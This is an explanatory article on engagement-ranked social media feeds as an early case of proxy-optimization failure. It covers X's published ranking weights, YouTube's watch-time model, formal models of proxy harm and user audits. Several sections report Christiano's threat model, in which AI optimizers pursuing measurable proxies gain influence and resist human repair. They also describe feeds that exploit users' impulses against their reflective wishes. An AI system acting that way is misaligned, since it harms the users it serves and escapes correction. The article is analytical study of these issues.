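# Engagement-optimizing social media feeds as an early case of proxy-optimization failure

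## Why are social media feeds compared with misaligned AI?

A social media feed is the stream of posts or videos that a person sees when they open a service such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. There are far more items than anyone could look at, so software called a recommender system picks some and puts them in order. Netflix also uses a recommender system, and search engines and shopping sites use similar software. *Beyond Engagement*, by researchers at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguishes content moderation, which means deciding what should not appear on a platform, from recommendation, which means selecting what each person sees out of the thousands or millions of items available. *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms* (Wisniak and Belli, 2024) cites an estimate that people collectively spend 12 billion hours a day on social media.

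Companies train these systems largely on engagement, meaning user behavior such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. A company can count these within seconds, but it is much harder to find out whether the last hour did the user any good. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of a goal that is harder to measure.

Crime figures are a familiar example of a proxy that goes wrong. A city wants less crime but cannot observe every crime, so it judges its police by the number that people report. Police can lower that number by policing better, but also by making reports tedious to file or convincing victims that nobody will follow up. Reports and crimes may fall together for a time, but police under enough pressure will find the easier methods, and then the figures improve while residents become less safe. Proxy failure begins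 when pushing the proxy further harms the real goal.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system optimizes or pursues and what the people it should serve want, so calling a system misaligned requires specifying whose wishes count. A feed that keeps people scrolling past midnight may suit the company and its advertisers but be misaligned with users who meant to go to bed. Most writers on feeds mean misalignment with users. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a structural mismatch between the behavior that algorithms predict and the human goals that those predictions should serve. In Lerman's account, the software works as designed, and the problem is the signals its builders chose.

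Her simplest case involves no personalization. In the MusicLab experiment, participants judged songs by unknown artists, listed in order of earlier downloads. Songs with a few early downloads moved up the list, where they drew more attention and more downloads. A handful dominated, popularity varied widely between identical versions of the experiment, and a song's quality (which the researchers measured in a control condition) predicted its popularity poorly. Ranking songs by downloads had helped make downloads a worse measure of quality.

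### The slow-failure story and its five steps

AI safety researchers worry mostly about systems far more capable than a feed, but one of the scenarios they describe resembles social media more closely than the others. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes AI failure in two parts and rejects the stock image of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. The second part, in which AI systems seek influence, ends in sudden breakdown. The first part is slower, and it is the one people see in social media feeds.

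Christiano argues that goals are easier to pursue when results can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for whatever would persuade him. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice cannot rely on trial and error, because no quick measurement can show whether the help succeeded. Institutions already lean toward goals they can measure easily. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between easily measured goals and other goals, since it can search through far more strategies than people can.

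His account can be divided into five stages, though he does not number them. First, people use the new power by building proxies for what they care about, such as profit for value to consumers, or a reported sense of security for actual safety. Second, pursuing the proxies no longer serves the goals, as companies profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints. Third, people cope for a while by recognizing the problems, improving the proxies and imposing ad hoc restrictions. Fourth, the system grows too complex for people to repair by reasoning, so they have to rely on trial and error for repairs too, which again requires an easily measured target. Fifth, large-scale attempts at a fix meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals," and people lose any real ability to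 influence where their society is going.

The post never mentions social media, so anyone who wants to test feeds against it has to translate.

| Step | What one would expect to see in social media | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A company optimizes a proxy | Ranking models score posts by predicted clicks, replies or watch time, and staff keep the changes that raise those numbers | Engagement carries little weight in ranking, or companies rank mainly by users' considered judgments |
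| The proxy diverges from the goal | Changes that raise engagement leave users worse off, or less satisfied on reflection | Engagement and users' considered judgments rise together even under heavy optimization |
| People repair it | Staff or outsiders spot a fault, the company changes the metric or adds a restriction, and the fault shrinks | Nobody notices the faults, or no repair has any effect |
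| Repair falls behind | New faults appear faster than people fix old ones, and engineers lose track of why a change helps or hurts | Repairs last, and known remedies work whenever a company uses them |
| Further repair meets resistance | Companies, advertisers and creators who depend on the ranking block or undo repairs that work | Platforms accept costly repairs, or legislatures impose them and the rules hold |

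Some of these rows are stronger evidence than others. Schools that teach to the test and hospitals that manipulate their waiting lists meet the top three without any AI, so a feed that also meets them is weak evidence for Christiano's story in particular. His story differs from these cases in that repair falls behind because complexity outgrows human reasoning. A company that leaves a working remedy unused because it would cost money is an example of resistance rather than of repair falling behind for this reason.

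Resistance to regulation is also hard to interpret. Christiano grants that in the short term the forces at work look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest, so a platform that lobbies against regulation fits his account and the much older one about firms and regulators equally well. Stronger evidence would be a fix that the release procedure filters out because a test finds that it lowers engagement, without anyone deciding against the users.

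He also expects no clear moment of alarm. In his story, people really do get richer for a while, and educated people disagree about whether things are going well. A long scientific dispute about whether feeds do harm should not count as evidence for either side. A reader who already believes the story can take the dispute as confirmation, but the same dispute would arise if feeds did rather little harm.

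### Who applied the idea to feeds

Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon connected recommender systems with misaligned AI in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, posted on 8 May 2019. The post links to Christiano's story, which had appeared on 17 March. They wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers compare problems by how much good an extra person or dollar could do. They argued that the most popular recommender systems optimize metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about," which is a milder claim than proxy failure. In their view, an aligned system would recommend what a user would choose with more information and more time to deliberate. For example, a user might tell it in plain language that she wants to get fit or see more of her friends, and it would adjust its recommendations slightly in that direction.

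Vendrov and Nixon recommended work on aligning feeds mainly because it could help align later AI. Anyone who aligns a feed has to learn people's values from language, work with limited human feedback, explain the software's choices to users and withstand manipulation by powerful outsiders. The same problems arise in aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, and feeds let researchers test ideas quickly on billions of users. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommender systems would solve 1 to 10 percent of the AGI alignment problem. They also guessed that if time spent on existing feeds is only 1 percent worse than it would be on aligned ones, the loss is a million quality-adjusted life years annually. Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that these numbers meant anything.

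They thought the project could backfire. Well-aligned feeds might give the public false confidence in AI in general, and the techniques behind them might stop working in more capable systems. A company that can reduce anger in its feed can also use that ability to increase it.

Their forecast conflicts with Christiano's on one point. They argued that, if their rough model of the industry was right, aligned recommender systems were inevitable, because companies and investors would invest heavily once somebody showed that such systems were practical and profitable. They thought ten to thirty researchers working for three to five years might make this happen three years sooner.

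In the comments, Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, pointed out that the post offered almost no evidence of harm. Two of its four links went to news articles, and a paper on phones and reduced cognitive capacity gave no reason to blame recommender systems rather than, for example, email. A note added to the post in October 2021 acknowledged that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but said the main argument did not strongly depend on it. A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender system said he did not know what "aligned" would mean there or how to measure it, since people would surely rather have Netflix's picks than random ones. Someone replied that they had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because these kept them on the site longer than they wanted.

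The comparison reached a much larger public through the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit founded by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. Vendrov and Nixon had opened their post with its warning about technology exceeding human vulnerabilities. On 9 March 2023 the organization gave a talk that connected the lessons of social media to the new generative AI, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*. Two weeks later, Harris and Raskin published a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) declared that "Social media was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost," and described large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as the second contact. Harris told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that the earlier AI only curated posts, and that nobody at the companies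 intended the addiction, loneliness and outrage that he says followed.

Harari and colleagues treat the damage as settled. They write that feeds increased polarization, undermined mental health and "unraveled democracy", citing press reports and a poll. They say that everyone knows the downside of social media, but no remedy came because too many social, economic and political institutions have become entangled with it. This is Christiano's last step without a bad actor, since dependence alone is enough to prevent a remedy.

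In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also made the comparison, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that "social media feeds are an example of misaligned AI". He argued that the algorithms clearly understand people's short-term preferences, and keep them scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preference. In February 2024 he had warned of "very subtle societal misalignments" through which things go wrong without ill intention (Fortune, 2024). He made the remark about feeds in parentheses, in an essay that Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, called a classic example of Altman's futurism. The remark is good evidence that the comparison has become common, but Altman gave no evidence that it is true of feeds. In September 2025 Altman (2025) announced Sora, OpenAI's own app for creating, sharing and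 viewing videos.

### Three separate claims

People who make the comparison tend to run three claims together:

1. **The harm claim:** feeds leave their users worse off.
2. **The proxy claim:** the harm comes from optimizing engagement in place of what users want.
3. **The AI claim:** the case of feeds teaches something about more capable AI.

A platform can harm its users without its engagement-based ranking being the cause. Suppose a teenager feels worse after looking at her classmates' holiday photographs, and would feel just as bad if the app showed every post from her friends in chronological order. Then the ranking did not cause the harm. An experiment in which people quit a platform can test whether the platform harms them, but it cannot separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of everything else they gave up. That requires changing the ranking while people keep using the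 platform. Lerman shows how easily the claim that social media causes harm can be confused with the claim that ranking does. She argues that polarization and worsening mental health are consequences of functional misalignment, but she also notes that researchers still debate whether social media causes the mental health problems at all. Her mechanism could operate as she describes and still explain little of the decline in mental health.

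The gap between what maximizes engagement and what users want can be minor. Most people might waste half an hour in the evening, regret it mildly, and forget about it.

The AI claim comes in two forms that need different support. Vendrov and Nixon treat feeds as a place to learn techniques, and feeds can serve that purpose whether or not they have harmed anyone, so they could concede Shah's point about harm and keep their conclusion. Shah's second objection does bear on that conclusion. He argued that a person whose real concern is AGI should work on whatever helps most with AGI, and he did not expect that to be recommender systems.

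Harari and colleagues treat feeds as a precedent for misaligned AI. Their comparison requires the harm claim and the proxy claim to be true, and also an argument that the precedent applies to different machines. Stuart Russell's claim that feeds change their users as well as cater to them would make the precedent more worrying if it held up. But feeds still differ considerably from the systems in Christiano's story. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* summarizes that story as one in which many agentic AI systems, which act on their own toward goals, grow steadily more general and come to run companies, law enforcement and logistics. Critics of the comparison object that a feed is a narrow tool for ordering posts, which the company running it could rewrite, so it reveals little about systems that people can no longer correct.

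## How does a feed decide what to show?

Much of what outsiders know about how feeds work comes from X, formerly Twitter, which published part of its ranking code in March 2023 and far more in 2026. Its For You feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't follow. When someone opens the feed, the software gathers candidate posts, predicts how that person would respond to each one, combines the predictions into a score for each post, and adjusts the order for variety and policy.

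### Gathering candidates and predicting responses

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post whose writer read the August 2026 code with AI help, traces a single request. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform. Phoenix represents every user and every post as a list of numbers. Training moves a user's list close to the lists of posts that the user tends to respond to, so Phoenix looks for posts whose lists are close to the user's. The result is a few thousand candidates. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for a Russian security site, adds that before ranking, the software drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

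A second Phoenix model then estimates how likely this user is to like each candidate, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty such predictions for each post. Among the listed predictions, the closest to a judgment of value is the chance that the user will press "not interested".

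The model learns these probabilities from logs. Each time the app shows someone a post, it logs which responses followed, and training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit those records as closely as possible. If the model gives each of a thousand posts a 2 percent chance of a like, about twenty should get one.

### The scoring formula

The software turns the predictions into one number:

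score(user, item) = Σₖ wₖ × P(k | user, item)

Here k runs over the possible responses, P(k | user, item) is the predicted probability that this user gives response k to this item, and wₖ is the weight on that response. The model learns the probabilities, but people at the company choose the weights, so they decide how many likes a reply is worth.

Twitter's first published figures gave a reply the same weight as 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's CSMaP, but the company soon replaced them. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a click through to a profile and 13.5 for a reply. Social Media Today reported a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and Hello AI's *X just open sourced its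 algorithm* puts the weight on a report to moderators at roughly −369.

Suppose the feed has two posts it could show a user. In post A, a columnist demands a citywide ban on bicycles. Post B is a stranger's photo of a restored bicycle. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's.

| Response | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 | Chance for post A | Chance for post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
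| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2% | 20% |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 5% | 1% |
| Report | −369 | −234 | 0.05% | 0% |

With the 2023 weights, and leaving out all other responses, the scores are:

- **Post A:** 0.5 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.05 − 369 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.51
- **Post B:** 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.26

Post A ranks first, although the user is ten times as likely to like post B. Almost all of post A's score comes from the predicted chance of a reply, and the formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one. The weight on reports limits this effect, since post B would rank first if the chance of the user reporting post A rose from 1 in 2,000 to slightly more than 1 in 840.

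As Antipov explains, each weight X published in August 2026 multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post, not the number of people who already have. Many people misread the weights and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, by dividing 234 (the size of the report weight) by 0.5 (the like weight). X's developers added a note that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight must be large to have any effect. By that figure, predicted reports subtract, on average, less than half of what predicted likes add.

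### Adjustments after the score

Ranking by score alone would make the feed repetitive, since a user's favorite author might have posted eight times that morning. X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, the third by about 0.44, and so on down to a floor of 0.25. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 percent of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. X can also move one post with few views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, which gives the model a chance to learn how people respond to it. A further step weighs each post's score against its similarity to other posts so that the feed does not fill with near-copies.

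The software selects fifty posts and shows thirty-five. The other fifteen are spares to replace posts that fail a final check against X's rules. This check is stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Software that places ads can then reorder the posts to keep ads from appearing next to unsuitable ones.

### What X changed after 2023

X published a new version on 20 January 2026, built around a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that it had adapted from its sister company's language model Grok-1, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the notes to the May release, the company claimed that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that engineers define for the model in advance, such as how often two users have exchanged messages.

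That changed the model's inputs much more than its objective. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that the May code still contained the weighted sum, with 22 weighted actions. The May release left out the weights, but X published them on 13 August. The weight on a reply had fallen to 5, and the weight on copying a link was 20.

With the August weights, post A scores 0.15 and post B 0.17, so the photograph now ranks first. But X also adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. If the user and the authors of both posts followed each other, the scores would be 0.90 and 0.32, and the argument about bicycles would rank first again. Comparisons across years are only rough, because the weights multiply the predictions of different models. Anyone with permission to edit a few weights can reverse the ranking without retraining the model,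 so critics who call a feed an easily rewritten tool are right on this point.

X kept editing the weights. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model's help, found after 24 November that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The weight on a like had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, so one "not interested" now cancelled about 79 likes instead of 86. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* presents the change as a heavier penalty, but relative to likes it was lighter. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies. X's description of the label says that predicted replies no longer count toward such a post's rank, though one switch is missing from the public code and Mick could not confirm that the rule was live. If it is, X has repaired a fault in its proxy, which had rewarded these posts for the replies they were predicted to get.

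Outsiders can use the published code to check the formula, but not to work out what it showed a particular person. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. X also released made-up data for experiments in place of its users' records. The missing records matter because two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out.

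### Predicting watch time

A video platform that ranks by predicted clicks rewards misleading titles, since a viewer who leaves after ten seconds has still clicked. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by YouTube engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, described a system that ranked by expected watch time instead. One network cut millions of videos to hundreds of candidates, and a second ranked those.

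They trained the second network to tell clicked videos from ignored ones, but counted each click in proportion to the seconds watched. An ignored video counted once. Trained this way, the network estimates the following odds:

odds = (total seconds watched) ÷ (number of times users ignored the video)

Suppose YouTube offers a video 1,000 times, and 40 people click and watch for 300 seconds each. The odds are 12,000 seconds watched ÷ 960 offers without a click = 12.5. This is close to the true average of 12 seconds per offer, and the odds are a good estimate of expected watch time as long as clicks are rare. A second video with a misleading title, also offered 1,000 times, draws 100 clicks of 30 seconds each. It would rank first by clicks, but its odds are only 3,000 ÷ 900 ≈ 3.3, so it ranks lower.

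Watch time was also meant to correct an earlier measure, but it had its own flaw, because people also watch for a long time when they are upset or too tired to stop. YouTube and Facebook have both changed their objectives since.

On X, predicted viewing time is one of many terms in a post's score. The August 2026 code gives 0.004 points for each predicted second, so 125 seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that in October Musk announced a model that predicts viewing time more accurately and another that looks for posts people will read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X did not disclose how much influence either model would have, and that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation. All these predictions concern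 the response to a single item, whereas a system trained by reinforcement learning could be rewarded for responses over many visits.

### The second optimizer

The company that runs the feed also optimizes, alongside its ranking software. Its teams constantly propose changes, such as a new weight, a better model, a larger thumbnail or one more notification, and try each one in an A/B test. They randomly assign users to the old or new version, wait perhaps two weeks, and compare a company-level metric such as daily users or time in the app. Changes that raise the metric usually go to everyone. Covington and colleagues wrote that YouTube continually adjusted its ranking objective based on live tests, which means that the test results took precedence over the formula.

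A company that keeps only the design changes that raise time spent is selecting for engagement, even where no model has engagement as its target. A designer may enlarge the reply button simply because it looks better, but the change stays only if time spent rises. After some years, the app consists largely of choices that raised time spent, whatever the designers intended. The individual gains can be tiny. Forty changes that each add 0.2 percent add about 8 percent together.

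The same filter can block a fix. Suppose a team lowers the reply weight to make the feed less argumentative, and the test finds that people spend 0.3 percent less time in the app. A simple rule against releasing changes that reduce time spent would reject it. Short tests make this worse, because a two-week test counts a user who spends more time arguing as a success, even if they delete the app in disgust six months later.

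How often this happens depends on which metrics a company uses and how strictly its managers follow them. A company can also track complaints or survey answers and reject changes that make them worse. X has not published the tests behind its weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reply weight fell because a test favored the change or because someone at X wanted fewer quarrels. X's leadership does watch time spent. When Musk announced the October models, he claimed that "user active seconds" were reaching new highs almost every day. IBTimes UK says nobody has independently verified that claim.

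If the metric is revenue, the company may not recommend what a user is most likely to choose, even if it knows the user's tastes perfectly. *Recommender Systems II* (2022), a set of Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes, shows that if item j earns rⱼ when a user chooses it, and the user chooses it with probability pⱼ, the company prefers j to item k whenever rⱼ/rₖ > pₖ/pⱼ. For example, the company would rather recommend a video that earns three times as much as another, even if the user is half as likely to choose it.

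### Why clicks are plentiful and considered answers scarce

Companies do ask users what they think. X reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, and Facebook has "interested" and "not interested" buttons. But companies get far fewer of these answers than behavioral records. Someone who scrolls past 300 posts a day produces 300 records of viewing time without pressing anything. If the same person answers one survey a month, the company has 9,000 behavioral records for each answer. Covington and colleagues said they trained on completed views instead of thumbs or surveys because there were orders of magnitude more of them, which mattered most for obscure videos that hardly anyone had rated.

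Wellbeing is even harder to measure. It changes over weeks, and exams, illness and the weather also affect it, so no one can tell which of 9,000 posts caused a change. A company can compare averages in an A/B test, but detecting a small effect takes many survey answers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations (a twentieth of the ordinary spread between people), it needs about 6,300 answers in each group. If one user in a hundred responds, it must ask 630,000 people per group, and those who respond may not be typical. A platform with a billion users can do that for an important decision, but it cannot get a wellbeing label for each post, which the ranking model would need in order to learn from wellbeing as it learns from clicks.

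Lerman argues that quick, emotional reactions vary less from person to person than reflective judgments do, which makes them easier to predict. If so, a model would learn to predict the reactions better even with equal amounts of data on both. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as a sign of interest.

Academic researchers have a similar habit. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that their field treats behavior as truth. Researchers typically test whether a model can find the items that people in old logs went on to click. A model gets no credit for finding something better that those people were never shown, because the logs contain no response to it.

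In October 2026 Meta began collecting more stated preferences from Facebook users. It announced in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that users can type what they want to see more or less of, and that the feed will adapt within the same session. The ranking combines this text with what the company already infers from likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals. Meta did not say which takes priority when they conflict, such as when a user asks for fewer arguments but keeps replying to them.

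## Do people endorse what they spend their time on?

A Facebook user who asks for fewer arguments but keeps replying to them gives the company conflicting evidence about what she wants. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what a person's behavior suggests she wants. Her endorsed preference is what she says she wants on reflection. If the two mostly agree, ranking by engagement serves users well and much of the criticism of feeds is unfounded. The claim that engagement is a failed proxy requires that the two differ, and that increasing engagement gives people less of what they endorse.

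### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of a user whose preferences conflict. They compare her to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, while she hopes he will put it out of reach. If she had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would have been fine. A platform is in a worse position than the host because it can't see whether it is serving chips or salad.

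In the model, the user looks at one item after another. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app, and gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. Each item also takes time that would be worth W to her elsewhere. Her impulsive self considers only the item on the screen. With probability p, the item appeals to it, and she moves on to the next one without thinking about whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

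On average, then, she sees 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) items that she doesn't want. Each of these extra items costs her W and gives her nothing:

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The company can observe only how many items she sees. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants five items per visit. If half of all items appeal to her impulsive self, she sees one more than she wanted, and her net benefit is 5 − 1 = 4. The company tests two changes to the feed. One keeps the content interesting for longer, and the other makes the feed harder to stop using.

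| Version of the feed | q | p | Items she wants | Extra items | Total items | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.857 | 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes lengthen the visit by a third, so an A/B test on time spent would give them the same score, even though one raises her benefit by 50% and the other lowers it by 50%.

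If the company keeps making the feed harder to put down until p = 5/6, her visit grows to ten items and her benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point, her reflective self stops opening the app, and she goes from viewing ten items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. Until then, the company would have seen engagement rise in every test.

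Most changes to a feed affect several of these quantities together. Suppose content that is harder to put down is also somewhat more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Her benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero by the time p reaches about 0.9. Time spent rises over the whole range, from five items to nearly fourteen. The company's early tests would have given it good reason to trust time spent as a measure, because at that stage time spent and benefit were rising together.

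Kleinberg and colleagues model a company that tries only to make users happy. It fails because it assumes that what users do shows what they prefer. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank people's feeds by their past clicks would make the same mistake. If the model is right, replacing advertising with subscriptions would therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

Kleinberg and colleagues generously assume that a user knows how weak her self-control is and never opens the app when she expects to be worse off for it. In their model, even the worst feed therefore leaves her no worse off than having no feed. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay could end up much worse off. They also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which a person who enjoys her idle evenings might dispute.

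*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to users who choose what to engage with in order to influence later recommendations. Suppose tempting videos hold a user for ten minutes each and rewarding ones for four. A feed that maximizes minutes will keep offering the tempting videos unless she refuses more than 60 percent of them, because at 60 percent they average 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes, the same as the rewarding ones. Refusing them means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the feed in effect trains the others. Adding a button that takes a little effort to use and only signals strong disinterest greatly reduces how far ahead users have to look.

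### When does maximizing a proxy do harm?

The two-selves model covers one user and one measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimizing any incomplete measure must end badly. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and an AI system maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommender system as an example. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and total value is the sum of the four. Because user attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so they use those two as the proxy. The starting values below are invented, but the rules are theirs, with a minimum of zero for each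 attribute.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system loses a little diversity and wellbeing but gains a lot of revenue and better engagement, so total value rises. Past the halfway stage, each further gain in the proxy lowers total value. The system keeps optimizing because the proxy does not measure this loss.

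Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off by any amount one cares to name. The conditions are roughly these:

- The attributes compete for something limited, so raising one must eventually lower another.
- Each attribute matters less the more of it there already is, or gets more expensive to increase.
- Some attribute that the proxy leaves out can fall very low.
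- Optimization continues without limit, and nobody changes the proxy.

Stated exactly, their first two conditions require that, for any level of value, the set of states that are within the resource limits and at least that good is compact. Loosely, nobody can keep moving in one direction without eventually running out of resources or dropping below that level.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak to guarantee harm in an actual case, because harm follows only if the neglected attributes can fall far enough, and often they can't. In the table, diversity and wellbeing can't fall below zero. If the chronological feed had started with 6 units of each instead of 7, its total value would have been 14, and maximizing the proxy would have made things very slightly better.

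The condition is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. A proxy can surely fail even if the worst outcome is only moderately bad. Neth replaces the condition with Actual Balance, which holds if at least one attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and driving it to that minimum would make things worse than they are now, whatever happened to everything else. If this holds, fully optimizing the proxy must leave things worse than they were at the start.

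Under Neth's condition, someone who thinks engagement ranking will end badly has to show that the ranking ignores something, such as sleep, whose complete loss no amount of good content could make up for. They also have to show that sleep is heading for its minimum, which is harder because users who are losing all their sleep can delete the app. Neth also stresses that his results hold only in the long run and give no rate, so a feed could satisfy his condition and still improve people's lives for years.

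Both works consider remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they regularly switch the proxy to whatever currently matters most, provided the system wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than they can react. Neth replies that this requires measuring everything that matters, and that anyone who could do that would not need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping optimization when things are visibly getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. He notes that optimization may continue anyway for legal or institutional reasons, which is close to the last of Christiano's five steps.

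### What Twitter users said about their feeds

We have to ask users to find out whether Twitter or Facebook has passed the point where more engagement means less value, because no theorem can establish this. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a preregistered audit for which they published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

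In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in shuffled order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel. The results below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the outcome was higher under engagement ranking than in the chronological feed.

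| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Engagement ranking produced much angrier timelines, and users barely preferred them. The overall effect on ratings was 0.06. If ratings followed a bell curve, users would rate a randomly chosen tweet from the ranked timeline above one from the chronological timeline about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, the effect was −0.18, which would correspond to about 45 times in 100. The ranked timeline also showed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (−0.17).

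According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Time spent therefore diverged from what people endorsed, which is the second of the five steps. The audit supports the stronger claim of proxy failure only for political tweets. For tweets in general, users were slightly more satisfied with the ranking than without it, and they also reported a little more happiness (0.12), along with more anger, sadness and anxiety.

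The audit's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and people may respond differently when rating twenty tweets in a survey than when scrolling in daily life. The algorithm also affected the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and users learn to write the kind of tweets it promotes. If the ranking has already made the chronological feed angrier, then comparing the two feeds understates the ranking's effect.

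### Feeds and personal values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2026) compared feeds with what people say they value in life. The study covered 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Each user filled in a standard psychological questionnaire on 19 values, such as tradition, humility and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from the algorithmic For You feed and from the Following feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows. The researchers used a language model to judge which values each post expressed.

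People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm had a weak tendency to promote posts expressing values they ranked low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.302 between a user's values and those in the Following feed. The correlation with the values that the algorithm amplified was −0.150.

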